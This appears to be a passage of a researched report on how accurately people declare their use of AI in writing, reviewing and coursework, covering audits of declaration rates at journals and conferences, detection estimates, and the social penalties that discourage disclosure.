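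Forgetting is only one possible explanation. Participants may have preferred to describe themselves as independent, or understood the roles differently from the AI that sorted their messages. The AI's labels matched those of human experts somewhat more than 70% of the time. Misclassification is probably not the main reason, though, because all but one of the participants accepted the analysis as accurate once they saw it with examples from their own chats. The study compares general impressions with years of messages, so it doesn't test whether someone can remember which paragraph of a report an AI wrote.

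*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) instead tested how well people predict their use of AI. One group was asked whether they would prefer to do various short tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, alone or with AI. A second group did the tasks with a chatbot available. The first group chose AI for 33% of the tasks, while the second used it for 47%. On the easier versions, the figures were 20% and 38%. For five of the tasks, almost nobody in the first group chose AI, but between 21% and 54% of the second group used it.

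The two groups were different people, so the study can't show that any individual was wrong about themselves, and it didn't require anyone to remember anything. The study is more relevant to declarations made before work starts, such as a consultancy's promise about how it will use AI on a report. The consultancy might honestly leave out dozens of small uses that nobody planned, so its final declaration shouldn't simply repeat the plan.

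People also overestimated how much time AI would save. In a second experiment by Yu and colleagues, they predicted an average saving of 55.7 seconds per task, but the actual saving was 7.5. They were good at predicting how long they would take alone, but they expected work with AI to take about 43 seconds when it took 86, partly because writing the prompt took so long. Experience didn't seem to correct this. In a third experiment, people who had just done two tasks with AI were less likely than others to agree that the next tasks would be quicker without it. All these tasks were short, so the figures don't carry over to a week's work on a report, but they are a reason to be wary of a writer's own estimate, in a declaration, of how much time AI saved.

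### How reliably people describe human contributions

People gave unreliable accounts of who did what long before chatbots existed. For 201 articles submitted from July 2001 to December 2002, the *Croatian Medical Journal* asked the corresponding author, who deals with the journal on behalf of the others, to tick which of 11 contributions each author had made. Four to six weeks later, it sent every author a blank copy of the same form and asked them to describe only their own work.

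Nearly 70% of the corresponding authors changed at least one answer about themselves. Only 4% changed their answer on whether they had helped to design the study, but about 20% did on whether they had drafted the article and 23% on whether they had given it final approval. Based on the corresponding authors' answers, 28.4% of their co-authors met the criteria for authorship, compared with 40.5% based on the co-authors' own answers.

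Poor memory may not be the main reason the answers were inconsistent. The form set out the criteria for authorship, so people could see which boxes they needed to tick, and the research team suspected that many had adjusted their answers to look better. Without an independent record of who had done what, the team could not tell which answers were wrong.

Changing the form can greatly change the answers. Researchers call people "honorary authors" if their declared contributions don't meet the criteria for authorship. *Author contributions to ecological publications* reports that at the same Croatian journal, 63% of authors were honorary when the form used broad categories, 55% when it asked an open question, and 19% when it used a checklist. In a randomised trial, *Quantification of Authors' Contributions and Eligibility for Authorship*, 64.7% of authors failed to meet the criteria when they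 answered yes or no to each contribution, compared with 13.8% when they rated how much they had contributed. Ratings may be more accurate, as the paper concludes, but they may also just make it easier for people to claim a little of everything.

Likewise, if a hospital replaced its open question about AI use with a checklist, declared use might double without any change in what staff did. To follow the trend, a manager would have to keep the form the same from year to year, or run both versions side by side for a while.

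People overestimate their share of joint work even when they have a record of it in front of them. Lepper, Mueller-Gastell and Wang (2023), in *(Over)claiming Credit in Collaborations*, had groups of three solve a riddle by text chat, then paid them to estimate accurately how much each member had contributed. Although they could see the whole chat, people gave themselves 51% of the credit on average, which adds up to 153% for a group of three. Outsiders who read the same chats gave each person about 33%.

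Fading memory does not seem to be the main cause of overclaiming. When Lepper and colleagues asked other groups three days later, without the chat in view, people overclaimed by about the same amount. In another task, group members took turns doing sums, so the researchers could count the correct answers. Participants still claimed more than 40% of the credit on average, and guessed that they had supplied more than 40% of the correct answers.

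Scientists make the same mistake about their papers. Herz, Dan and colleagues (2020) found in *Authors overestimate their contribution to scientific work, demonstrating a strong bias* that most authors overestimated their contribution, whatever their position in the author list. In a reply, *The individual and the team in collaborative science*, the biochemist Herschlag (2020) compared this to sharing a home, where he is more aware of the time he spends cleaning up after a roommate than of the time the roommate spends cleaning up after him.

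Some of this overclaiming is sincere. Kinnl, Moeller and Walter (2023) had people work in pairs and paid some of them to report their own contribution truthfully. Men and women both still overestimated it, by similar amounts. (Men exaggerated more than women when the payment rewarded exaggeration.)

People probably overlook an AI's work in the same way, and perhaps more so, because it takes seconds while their own editing can take an hour. This is a guess, because these studies involved people sharing credit with other people, and someone who feels competitive towards a colleague may not feel that way about a chatbot.

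In the riddle experiment, people who first discussed their contributions with their teammates, and knew the teammates would see their claims, overclaimed by 12.5 percentage points instead of 18. A chatbot won't dispute its user's account, but two colleagues who worked on the same report could fill in the declaration together.

### Text that people neither own nor credit

People sometimes know that an AI wrote something and still don't mention it. Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) ran two experiments for *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, with 30 and 96 people, in which GPT-3 generated personal texts such as postcards. Participants generally didn't consider themselves the owners or authors of the AI's text, but they often didn't credit the AI when they published it. Tailoring the text to the participant made no difference to this effect, though people felt more ownership when they had more influence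 over what the AI wrote.

In the second experiment, participants believed that a human ghostwriter had written some of the texts. They were more willing to consider the ghostwriter the owner than they were to consider an AI the owner, and the gap between their private views of ownership and the credit they gave publicly was even wider. People apparently treated the AI much as they would treat a human ghostwriter.

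No rule told these participants to credit the AI, and few people expect a postcard to list contributors. The participants might have answered truthfully if a form had asked them directly, so the experiments are better evidence of whether people credit AI voluntarily than of whether they would declare it when asked. When nobody asks, a missing credit doesn't show that the writer forgot about the AI or thought the words were their own.

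Asking people whether a piece of work feels like theirs wouldn't establish what the AI did. *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (Wei, Subbiah and colleagues, 2026) asked people to describe one task they had done with AI that felt like their own and one that didn't. Respondents tended to disown work they had only approved. As one put it, "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge." They felt work was theirs if they had led it, or had argued with the AI and rewritten what it produced.

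Respondents were also less sure that they could have done the work they felt was theirs without AI. For that work, 42% said they definitely could have, compared with 63% for the work they disowned. Two people had long wanted to make children's books or graphic novels but couldn't draw, and they felt strong ownership of the illustrated work AI helped them make. The work respondents disowned was more often routine, such as emails they could easily have written themselves.

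Wei and colleagues had only 52 complete responses, mostly from heavy AI users in their own networks, so the percentages are very rough. The illustrated books are still a useful example, because their creators could sincerely call them their own work although an AI drew every picture. A publisher who needed to know which pictures came from an AI would have to ask that specifically, not just whether the work was the creator's own. Respondents' willingness to disclose AI use was a separate matter, and depended heavily on how they expected colleagues or clients to react.

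### Writing it down during the work

Anyone who needs an accurate declaration should record what the AI did as they work. By the time they fill in a form at the end, even an honest person may have forgotten the details. Zindulka and colleagues suggest annotating drafts and saving intermediate versions, and stress that notes should cover ideas as well as text. The consultant could take a few seconds to add the comment "chatbot suggested checking resurfaced roads" to the draft. Most of the researchers in the Oxford University Press survey kept no such record as they worked.

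Saved chats help, but they are an incomplete record. If the consultant reads a suggestion on Monday and writes it up from memory on Thursday, the report's version history will show a person typing what looks like an original sentence. The chat will show the suggestion, but not whether the consultant had already thought of it. Software can collect some of these records automatically, but only the consultant can connect them, which is much easier to do on the day.

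People should record their checks in the same way. Nearly a quarter of the corresponding authors in Croatia gave two different answers about whether they had approved their own article, so a lawyer shouldn't rely on a general memory of having checked a brief. Ticking off each quotation after comparing it with the reported case is safer. A lawyer who is interrupted after the twelfth quotation then knows to start again at the thirteenth.

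Zindulka and colleagues also recommend keeping AI's role consistent, since people remembered sources better when they did the whole task with AI or the whole task without it. This is reasonable if it means, for example, using a chatbot only for ideas and not for rewriting. It would be bad advice for a doctor who has an AI draft of a message to a patient. If a dosage instruction is unclear, the doctor should rewrite it, even if mixing the two sources makes it harder to remember who wrote what.

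The form at the end is still useful if it sends people back to their notes. Asking them to look through their chats and list the findings that an AI first suggested is better than asking "How much did AI contribute?", because the riddle solvers misjudged their shares even with the transcript in front of them. The form should also let people answer "I don't know" and state whether they are working from notes or from memory. A second clinician who reads "I think I wrote the dosage paragraph myself, but I have no notes" has good reason to check that paragraph, whereas a compulsory yes or no would have hidden the doubt.

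## Finding out how many people declare

An honest "I have no notes" is useful to a second clinician, but many people who use AI leave the declaration form blank. Researchers who counted declarations at several universities, journals and conferences found rates from about 0.1% of published papers to 64% of conference submissions.

Most of these counts are declaration rates, the share of all submissions that declare AI use. A manager usually wants to know how many of the people who used AI declared it. Suppose a firm produces 100 reports, uses AI on 50 of them and declares it on 10. The declaration rate is 10%, but the share of AI-assisted reports with a declaration is 20%. To calculate the second figure, somebody needs a way other than the declarations to find out who used AI.

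One way to find out is to ask researchers. *Conducting Eating Disorder Research in the Era of Generative AI* includes a survey in which 110 researchers said they used generative AI. Of these, 35 (32%) had disclosed it and 75 had not, mostly because they considered the use too minor or a declaration unnecessary. A journal editor would want to know the share of AI-assisted papers that declare it, which may differ from this 32%. A researcher who declared AI use on one paper but not on nine others could truthfully answer "yes", and six of the 75 who answered "no" hadn't yet published any AI-assisted work.

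### Students who were asked twice

Accounts differ on what Chahna Gonsalves's 2024 study at King's Business School in London found. According to Kohli, who interviewed Gonsalves, 74% of the students who used AI did not declare it, although the declaration form was mandatory. A Loughborough University blog post describes the finding as 74% of students failing to declare AI use, which could include students who had none to declare.

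The difference changes the estimated share of AI users who declared their use. If 66 of every 100 students used AI, as in a 2024 student survey that Loughborough also quotes, about 17 of the 66 declared it on Kohli's version. If the 74% instead refers to all students, 26 declared it, or 39% of the users. Most users didn't declare it in either case, but about 50% more did in the second. Kohli's version is probably better because it comes from an interview with the researcher, though Kohli doesn't explain how the study identified the AI users.

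Surveys don't settle how many students use AI either. Loughborough cites a 2025 survey in which 92% did. Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026) reports a survey of more than 6,000 students at UK universities in which almost a third said they didn't use AI in their studies.

An operations management course at the London School of Economics got round this problem by asking the same students twice. Hoang, Schulte and Horozoglu (2025) report in *AI Use in Assessment in Management Courses* that 219 students completed a declaration in 2023/24, and 17% said they had used AI. In a second round, 55 of the 182 students who had answered "no" changed their answer to "yes", which raised the declaration rate to 42%.

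Eventually, 92 students declared AI use, and 60% of them had at first denied it. The true number of users may be higher, since some may have answered "no" both times. Hoang and colleagues don't explain why so many answers changed. ChatGPT and Grammarly were the most common tools, so perhaps some students hadn't thought of a grammar checker as AI until someone asked again. On a smaller course in the same study, 34% of 58 students declared AI use the first time, twice the initial rate on the larger course.

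### What journals and conferences have counted

Some publishers ask about AI use when authors submit a manuscript. BMJ Group made the question compulsory in April 2024. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues) found declarations of AI use in 1,431 of the 25,114 manuscripts (5.7%) that BMJ Group journals received from then until November. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* (Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues) found them in 2,257 of 82,829 manuscripts (2.7%) at 13 JAMA Network journals. The share at those journals rose from 1.6% in September 2023 to 4.2% in May 2025.

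Other researchers looked for declarations in published articles. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, found the lowest rate, with 76 of 75,172 papers from many fields disclosing AI help with writing. Ans, Maggio and colleagues (2026), in *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals*, found 51 declarations in 2,046 articles. *Lexical Diffusion* counted 28 in 633 articles from one ophthalmology journal. The newest audit, Cokyasar's *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026), used a random sample of 12,866 engineering articles, including paywalled ones. The share declaring AI writing help rose from zero to 3.7% in 2025.

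Declaration rates are much higher at computer science conferences. Mohapatra and Pruthi analysed 13,867 declarations, which came from 64% of the papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and 40% of those accepted at EMNLP 2025.

There are also estimates of how many authors in some of these groups actually used AI. Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Large Language Model Usage in Scientific Papers*, used word frequencies to estimate that language models had modified up to 22% of computer science papers. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) ran a detector on articles in JAMA Network Open, one of the 13 JAMA Network journals, and by March 2025 it was flagging 11.2% of them. Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, ran a detector on manuscripts submitted to ten cancer research journals, and it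 flagged 23% of abstracts in 2024. *Nature* reported that it flagged 36% in early 2025, while authors declared AI use on 9% of submissions.

| Audit | Period | Where the declaration was sought | Declaration rate | Independent estimate of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King's Business School, in Kohli | Study from 2024 | Mandatory coursework form | 26% of AI users (not of all students) | None reported |
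| Hoang and colleagues, 219 students | 2023/24 | Course survey, in two rounds | 17%, then 42% | None |
| He and Bu, 75,172 papers | From 2023 | Methods and acknowledgements of published papers | 0.1% overall, 0.43% in early 2025 | About 17% in early 2025, from word frequencies |
| AlFayyad and colleagues, 25,114 manuscripts | April to November 2024 | Submission to BMJ Group | 5.7% | 50–76% of researchers in general surveys |
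| Perlis and colleagues, 82,829 manuscripts | September 2023 to May 2025 | Compulsory question on submission | 2.7% | 11.2% of articles flagged at one of the journals |
| Evanko and Di Natale, 11,959 abstracts | 2024 | Not counted | Not counted | 23% flagged |
| The same cancer journals, in *Nature* | Early 2025 | Submission | 9% | 36% of abstracts flagged |
| Ans and colleagues, 2,046 articles | January to July 2025 | Published article | 2.5% | None |
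| *Lexical Diffusion*, 633 articles | January 2024 to May 2026 | Published article | 4.4% | None |
| Cokyasar, sample of 12,866 articles | Rate for 2025 | Full published text | 3.7% | No percentage, but typical AI words up 99% on trend |
| Mohapatra and Pruthi, 3,216 EMNLP papers | 2025 | Accepted paper or its checklist | 40% | Up to 22% in computer science, from earlier papers |
| Mohapatra and Pruthi, 19,525 ICLR papers | 2026 conference | Submitted paper | 64% | Up to 22% in computer science, from earlier papers |

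### Why the rates differ so much

It is tempting to read the table as a ranking of honesty, with computer scientists at the top. But a declaration rate depends on at least four things:

declaration rate = u × c × h × f

Here u is the share of authors who used AI, c is the share of those users whom the rule covers, h is the share of covered users who declare, and f is the share of declarations that the auditor finds. (This ignores people who declare when they don't have to.) Suppose half of all authors use AI, half of those users use it only for editing, which the rule exempts, 40% of the rest declare it, and the auditor finds half of the declarations. The declaration rate is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 5%. If the rule covers editing too and the auditor finds every declaration, the rate is 20%, although authors are no more honest than before.

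He and Bu's search probably missed some declarations because it covered only the methods and acknowledgements. Their review of journals' instructions found that the second most common place for a declaration was a section just before the references. They were also more likely to obtain papers from open-access publishers, because a program had to be able to download the text.

An auditor can also overcount declarations, since many papers mention ChatGPT because it is what they study. Cokyasar separated these from papers whose authors had used AI to write, and read every stored document that the search flagged. The study by He and Bu used a language model to make the same distinction.

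Published articles don't always show what authors told the journal. Perlis and colleagues found that authors declared AI use on 4.1% of submissions to JAMA Network Open, whereas *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* describes only a small number of acknowledgements in the journal's published manuscripts. Some declarations may appear only in the submission system. The journal will also have rejected some of the manuscripts, and editors at the cancer journals rejected manuscripts with AI-generated text before peer review considerably more often than other manuscripts.

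ICLR's disclosure rule probably explains much of its high declaration rate. The conference required authors to disclose any use of a language model, and later announced that it would reject without review any paper with extensive undisclosed use. Most publishers exempt basic editing, which nearly all the ICLR declarations mention. Cokyasar found that four in five of the engineering declarations came from a single publisher. That publisher's instructions or forms are a likelier explanation than unusual candor among the engineers who publish there.

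Fields and years differ too. Computer scientists took up AI tools early, and use has spread quickly since. Cokyasar cites a Wiley survey in which 84% of researchers used AI tools in August 2025, up from 57% a year earlier. But medical education journals still had a declaration rate of only 2.5% in the first half of 2025, so the year doesn't explain all of the variation. Even EMNLP and ICLR, which share a field and fall within about a year of each other, differ in their rules and in whether the audit included rejected papers. Nobody has compared two groups that differ in only one of these ways, so we can't say how much each contributes.

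The choice of denominator can cause smaller differences. For the journal *Academic Medicine*, Ans and colleagues give a rate of 0.66%, which is two declarations among all 303 articles. They examined only the 135 empirical articles for declarations, and the rate among those would be 1.5%.

AlFayyad and colleagues report that the percentage of submissions declaring AI use was highest in Europe, at 31.0%, and lowest in Oceania, at 1.0%. The European figure can't be a declaration rate, because 31% of the 6,523 European submissions would be about 2,022, more than the 1,431 declarations worldwide. The numbers make sense if 31% of the declarations came from Europe. That would be about 444 declarations, or 6.8% of European submissions, compared with 2.0% for Oceania. These rates fit the study's separate finding that the odds of declaring were 3.6 times as high in Europe as in Oceania.

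### What the 40-to-1 ratio divides

He and Bu report that in the first quarter of 2025, only one paper formally disclosed AI use for every 40 that showed statistical evidence of it. They calculated this ratio by dividing what they call the AI content proportion by the declaration rate. Since 0.43% of papers declared AI use, the AI content proportion must have been about 17%.

They estimated that proportion from the adjectives in large groups of abstracts. The method treats the adjectives as a mixture of human and AI writing:

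observed frequency = (1 − α) × human frequency + α × AI frequency

The unknown α is the proportion of AI content. Suppose "crucial" makes up 1 in every 1,000 adjectives in human abstracts and 11 in every 1,000 in AI ones. If it makes up 2.7 in every 1,000 in a new batch of abstracts, then α is (2.7 − 1) ÷ (11 − 1), or 17%. The real calculation finds the value of α that best fits all the adjectives at once.

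This gives an estimate for the batch but doesn't identify which papers used AI. An α of 17% could mean that AI wrote 17% of the abstracts entirely, or that it wrote half of each of 34% of them. In the second case, there would be about 80 AI-assisted papers for each declaration instead of 40. The phrase "papers showing statistical evidence" is therefore misleading, because the evidence is for the batch as a whole. He and Bu warn that the method doesn't support definite judgements on individual manuscripts.

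The ratio also can't show how many authors broke a rule. The method doesn't distinguish polishing from writing, and many journals exempt polishing. If three-quarters of the AI-assisted papers had involved only exempt editing, the ratio for the rest would be at most about 10 to 1. Of the 5,114 journals He and Bu reviewed in January 2025, 1,529 had no AI policy they could identify. Any declarations outside the two sections they searched would lower the ratio further. The rate for a single quarter is also imprecise, because the whole sample contains only 76 declarations.

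Other errors push the ratio the other way. In early 2024, several research teams publicised words that chatbots overuse, and Gray reports that authors then stopped using some of them. If authors delete the telltale words but keep using AI, a word-based estimate will be too low. Gray uses words that kept becoming more common after that, and estimates that AI had a part in about 12% of all papers in 2024.

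Bradford's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use* quotes Alex Glynn, a data scientist at the University of Louisville, who agreed that the true level of undisclosed use is probably higher than He and Bu calculated. Glynn rejected their suggestion that authors who don't declare AI use are being cautious. "I would describe it as a lie," he said, and compared it to hiding a conflict of interest. That is a fair description of an author who knew the rule covered their use and still didn't declare it. He and Bu's data can't show how many authors did this, and Glynn himself complained that journals' exemptions for "light editing" have no clear boundary.

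He and Bu's broader conclusion is better supported. AI writing increased about equally fast in journals with and without a policy, and three other detection methods gave similar trends. The policies may have had little effect on declarations too. About two-thirds of the 76 declarations appeared in journals with an AI policy, which is close to the share of journals that had one, roughly 70%. He and Bu point out that many papers in the sample could have been written before their journal's policy existed, so the policies may still have an effect later.

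### Comparing declarations with flagged manuscripts

The cancer journals allow a better comparison because the detector scored each abstract separately. By *Nature*'s figures, for every 100 manuscripts from early 2025, the detector flagged 36 abstracts and authors declared AI use on nine manuscripts. Even if all nine were among the flagged 36, the other 27 had no declaration. At most one in four flagged manuscripts therefore came with a declaration. That maximum is still poor, but it is much higher than one in 40.

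False alarms can explain very few of the 27. When Evanko and Di Natale ran the detector on 18,467 abstracts from before ChatGPT's release, it wrongly flagged 40, or 0.22%. If it wrongly flagged the same share of all the abstracts it checked in 2024, about 26 of the 2,749 it flagged would be mistakes. But the detector doesn't distinguish text that AI wrote from text that AI translated or edited, so an editor would still have to ask those authors how they used AI.

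The opposite error, missing AI use, was much larger at JAMA Network Open. The detector flagged only 40% of papers whose authors declared using a language model. If it misses undeclared use equally often, the 11.2% of articles it flagged in March 2025 would imply AI use in roughly a quarter of all articles that month. This estimate is very rough because few papers carried a declaration, and authors who declare may have used AI more or less heavily than those who don't. But it suggests that the detector figures in the table's last column are better read as minimums.

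Survey figures, by contrast, overstate how many authors have AI use to declare. AlFayyad and colleagues cite surveys in which 50% to 76% of researchers use AI, but these surveys cover any use in research. A scientist who asked a chatbot to explain a statistical test last year counts as a user but may have had nothing to declare on this year's manuscript. Dividing 5.7% by 76% would therefore understate the share of BMJ authors who declared AI use when they should have.

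At the computer science conferences, authors declared AI use far more often than the independent estimate of 22% would predict. This is partly because the estimate comes from earlier papers. It is also because ICLR's rule covers light editing, which is hard to detect from word counts. Declarations can therefore be higher or lower than estimated use, and a small gap doesn't prove that everyone declared.

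### What a high rate tells a reader

Most declarations of AI use at ICLR were about grammar. According to Mohapatra and Pruthi, about 62% of all submissions declared using AI for editing, compared with about 10% for code and 1.4% for synthetic data. So a consultancy that declares AI use on 64% of its reports might impress a ministry official even if most of those declarations are about grammar.

Each of the 95 identical ICLR statements also counts toward the 64% as much as a declaration that an author wrote with care. Removing these copies would barely change the rate, because they are less than 1% of the total, but Mohapatra and Pruthi found other duplicates too.

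Declarations are rare, and the few that exist are not necessarily detailed. At the BMJ journals, 87% of the authors who declared AI use said it had improved their writing. Of the 25,114 submissions, 44 declared AI help with collecting or analysing data, and 15 with code. At the JAMA journals, half of the declared uses were for language and editing, and 11.8% were for data analysis and statistics. An editor deciding which statistics to recalculate would learn almost nothing from the other 99% of manuscripts, and couldn't assume that their authors had worked without AI.

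Ans and colleagues read all 51 declarations from the medical education journals. The declarations averaged 43 words, and most named the tool, accepted responsibility for the text, and described the use in only a word or two, such as "editing" or "translation". Ans and colleagues call this "safe" disclosure and suspect it is more performative than informative. Of the 51 articles, 42 came from countries where English isn't the main language. Authors there seem to use AI more, but a reader who treated declarations as a warning sign would mostly be checking the work of people writing in a second language.

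A firm that declares AI use on only 5% of its reports could give its clients more useful information than a firm that declares it more often, if each declaration identified the calculation the AI did and the person who checked it. An official comparing two organisations should therefore count only the declarations that contain the fact they need. For a road-accident report, that fact might be that AI wrote the code for a particular table, and a declaration about grammar would not count.

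### Reviewers who agreed not to use AI

A promise to use no AI is harder to test than a declaration of use, because there is no description to compare with the work. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) partly tested such a promise in 2026, with its peer reviewers rather than its authors. One of its two rules banned language models from reviewing altogether, and the other allowed reviewers to use them to understand papers and polish reviews. Reviewers said which rule they preferred, and the organisers applied the ban only to those who had picked it or said they would accept either.

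*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that 506 of these reviewers nonetheless used a language model, in 795 reviews. A person confirmed every case. Of the 506, 51 used one in more than half of their reviews. Many reviewers at the conference review in return for having their own papers considered. Because 398 of them broke the ban, the organisers rejected 497 of their papers, about 2% of all submissions.

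The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews at the conference, but that total includes reviews by people who were free to use AI, so the rate among reviews covered by the ban was higher. If the ban had covered half of all reviews, for instance, the rate would have been about 2%. Agarwal and colleagues don't say how many reviews it covered. Their check was also easy to evade and caught mainly reviewers who pasted a whole paper into an AI tool and copied out its answer, so the real number of broken promises must be higher, perhaps much higher.

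These reviewers had been offered a rule that allowed some AI use and had agreed to the stricter one, so they had not simply overlooked a tick-box. Similarly, Evanko and Di Natale's detector flagged 4.8% of reviewers' comments at the cancer journals in 2024, after the journals had banned AI from peer review in late 2023. In the UK student survey, 67% of those who used AI in their studies said they wouldn't use it on an assessment if told not to. The other third didn't give that assurance, even to a researcher.

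### Estimating the rate in a workplace

A hospital's declaration rate may understate AI use, because clinicians may not declare every use. The London School of Economics course suggests an easy way to estimate how many uses go undeclared. Suppose clinicians send 400 messages in a week and declare AI use on 20. The manager picks 50 of the other 380 at random and asks each sender, the same day, to check their chat history and answer again. If the senders find that they used AI on 15 of the 50, that suggests about 114 undeclared uses among the 380. Clinicians would then have used AI on about 134 messages and declared it on 20, or about 15%.

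With a sample of only 50, the true number of undeclared uses could easily be 70 or 160. Some clinicians will also answer "no" twice, so the manager should treat the 15% as probably too low. It is still far more useful than the 5% on the forms. If the hospital sends only declared messages to a second clinician, the manager now knows that the second clinician does not see most of the messages that AI helped to write.

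## Giving people reason to declare truthfully

Some of the clinicians behind those undeclared messages will have forgotten using AI or thought it too minor to mention. Others may have decided that declaring it would only make colleagues think less of them, and that nobody was likely to find out. Students weigh the same things when they reach the tick-boxes on a cover sheet.

An inequality describes the choice for someone who cares only about their own interests. D is the declaration penalty, the loss of marks, trust or standing that follows from declaring AI use. If the person stays silent, q is the chance that somebody finds out and S is the sanction that follows. Declaring is the better option when:

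D < q × S

Suppose a student expects to lose 5 marks by declaring AI help, and 60 marks if the university discovers that they hid it. Declaring loses fewer marks on average only if q, the chance of discovery, is above 5 ÷ 60, or 8.3%. If the university discovers one hidden use in 50, a student who hides it loses an average of 1.2 marks, so a selfish student keeps quiet.

The university could raise S, but even if it took away all 100 marks, q would still have to exceed 5%. Cutting D from 5 marks to 1 lowers the threshold to 1.7%. Unlike a harsher sanction, it also does no extra harm to a wrongly accused student.

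Students have no incentive to declare a forbidden use if they lose the same 60 marks for admitting it as for getting caught. Declaring would lose them fewer marks on average only if 60 < q × 60, which is impossible because q, the chance of getting caught, can't be more than 1. A university that wants students to admit forbidden use has to punish them less for admitting it than for getting caught.

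### What the inequality leaves out

Many people dislike lying even when nobody will find out. Adding that discomfort as a cost, h, measured in marks, gives:

D < (q × S) + h

With q at 2%, the student in the example declares if lying feels worse than losing 3.8 marks. This discomfort, h, is hard to measure, but surveys suggest that many students feel some. In the UK survey reported by Times Higher Education, only 5.2% of habitual AI users admitted using it "most of the time" or "always" when they knew they weren't allowed to. The true share is probably higher, since students who break the rules may also hide it from researchers. Wonkhe's *Trained to stop learning* surveyed 1,055 students at 52 UK institutions and found that ethics and the value of learning mattered far more than the risk of detection when they decided how to use AI.

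The inequality also depends on people knowing the rules. One student in Wonkhe's focus groups wanted to know what an assignment permitted. Her department sent her to the academic integrity lead, who also ran the module and told her to ask the academic integrity lead. She stopped asking and stayed up all night doing the work without AI. Another student had one tutor who encouraged using AI as a guide and a second who ruled it out. That student then had to sign a statement that they hadn't used it.

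Fear of a false accusation can push people toward declaring AI use or away from it. In *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026), people with machine learning expertise guessed the origin of research abstracts and suspected AI in 18 of 32 cases where a person had written the abstract alone. A student who wrote unaided might reasonably worry that a marker will suspect AI. If declaring some AI help would prevent an accusation, and the chance of a wrongful 60-mark sanction is above 8.3%, a selfish student should claim help they never had.

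But admitting to a little AI help can make people suspect more. Akpinar and colleagues mention a doctoral student whom the University of Minnesota expelled after accusing him of using AI to generate exam answers. He maintained that he had used it only to check his grammar.

### How much a declaration costs

Most experiments measure D as lost trust or a lower opinion of the person. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments that Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran with more than 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Clients trusted graphic designers 20% less after a declaration, and investors trusted firms 18% less if the firms' adverts disclosed AI use. Trust fell even when the person said that AI had only proofread the work, or that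 a human had reviewed it. *The transparency dilemma*, the paper on these experiments, reports that trust also fell whether the declaration was voluntary or compulsory, so making everyone declare doesn't remove the penalty.

In a later experiment from *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann asked 94 people to imagine working at a warehouse and read a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Some saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the rest saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in him was 2.38 in the first group and 2.81 in the second, a moderate difference of 0.46 standard deviations. People who knew he had used ChatGPT also thought his way of working was less typical and that he was less committed to his job and less authentic.

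People are likely to judge AI use in a dismissal letter harshly, because they expect a manager to take personal care over it. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports far less criticism of AI use for practical tasks, such as writing code or organising schedules, than for social ones. Even so, programmers seem to be judged less favourably for using AI. In *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) had 1,026 engineers review identical code. Those who believed that its author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower on average, and the difference was larger for women and older workers.

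Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) found the same pattern in office work in four experiments with 4,439 people, reported in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*. Employees expected others to think less of them for using AI, and participants did judge people who got help from AI to be lazier, less competent and less diligent than people who got other help or none. A poster by Reif and colleagues, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), reports that people who didn't use AI themselves were also less likely to hire people who did, in a task that gave them an incentive to choose well.

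Schilke and Reimann also found that trust falls further if somebody else exposes the AI use. In *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (University of Arizona, 2025), they conclude that being upfront may be the better policy. That depends on q, the chance of exposure. If exposure reduces trust twice as much as declaring does, a selfish person should stay silent unless q is above 50%.

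### Where the experiments disagree

Akpinar and colleagues found no such penalty for AI editing. They had a language model edit abstracts that people had written before ChatGPT, and also write a new abstract from each full paper. Sixty-nine readers, most with doctorates or working towards one, rated the abstracts. About half of them knew which version they were reading. The table gives their average trust on a scale from −2 to 2.

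| Version | Readers who knew its origin | Readers who had to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Human-written, AI-edited | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| AI-written | 0.54 | 0.51 |

Readers who knew the origin scored the AI-edited version about as well as the human one. The scores in the right-hand column weren't significantly different from neutral, so readers generally trusted abstracts more when they knew the source.

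Readers' different assumptions may explain part of the conflict with Schilke and Reimann. People who saw only a loading symbol had little reason to think of AI, so silence protected the managing director. Akpinar's readers had to guess whether AI was involved, and they suspected it even in human work. If readers suspect AI anyway, an author has less to gain by hiding it. The declaration penalty could therefore shrink as AI use becomes normal, although the abstracts study is small and all its participants used language models themselves.

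People may also think less of an author without thinking less of the text. In *Know Your Author* (2026), a study of short fiction, readers rated the same story about equally whether or not it carried an AI label, but they assumed the labelled version had taken much less time to write. Akpinar and colleagues cite similar work by Rae, in which readers trusted the text equally but thought creators were less qualified if they had used AI. A ministry might likewise accept the figures of a consultant who declares AI use, but hire someone else next time.

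Readers' judgments also depend on how much the AI did. *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) found that readers credited writers with less ownership of a text when they knew that AI had edited it. According to the summary in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026), those readers marked AI-generated writing down more than AI-edited writing.

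Leysen and colleagues tested how AI systems that review papers respond to declarations of AI use. They took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027, where every submission must now contain a statement on AI use, and changed only that statement. Six AI reviewers then produced 23,652 reviews, with ratings from 0 to 10. Declaring help with writing, code or research made no significant difference compared with declaring no AI use.

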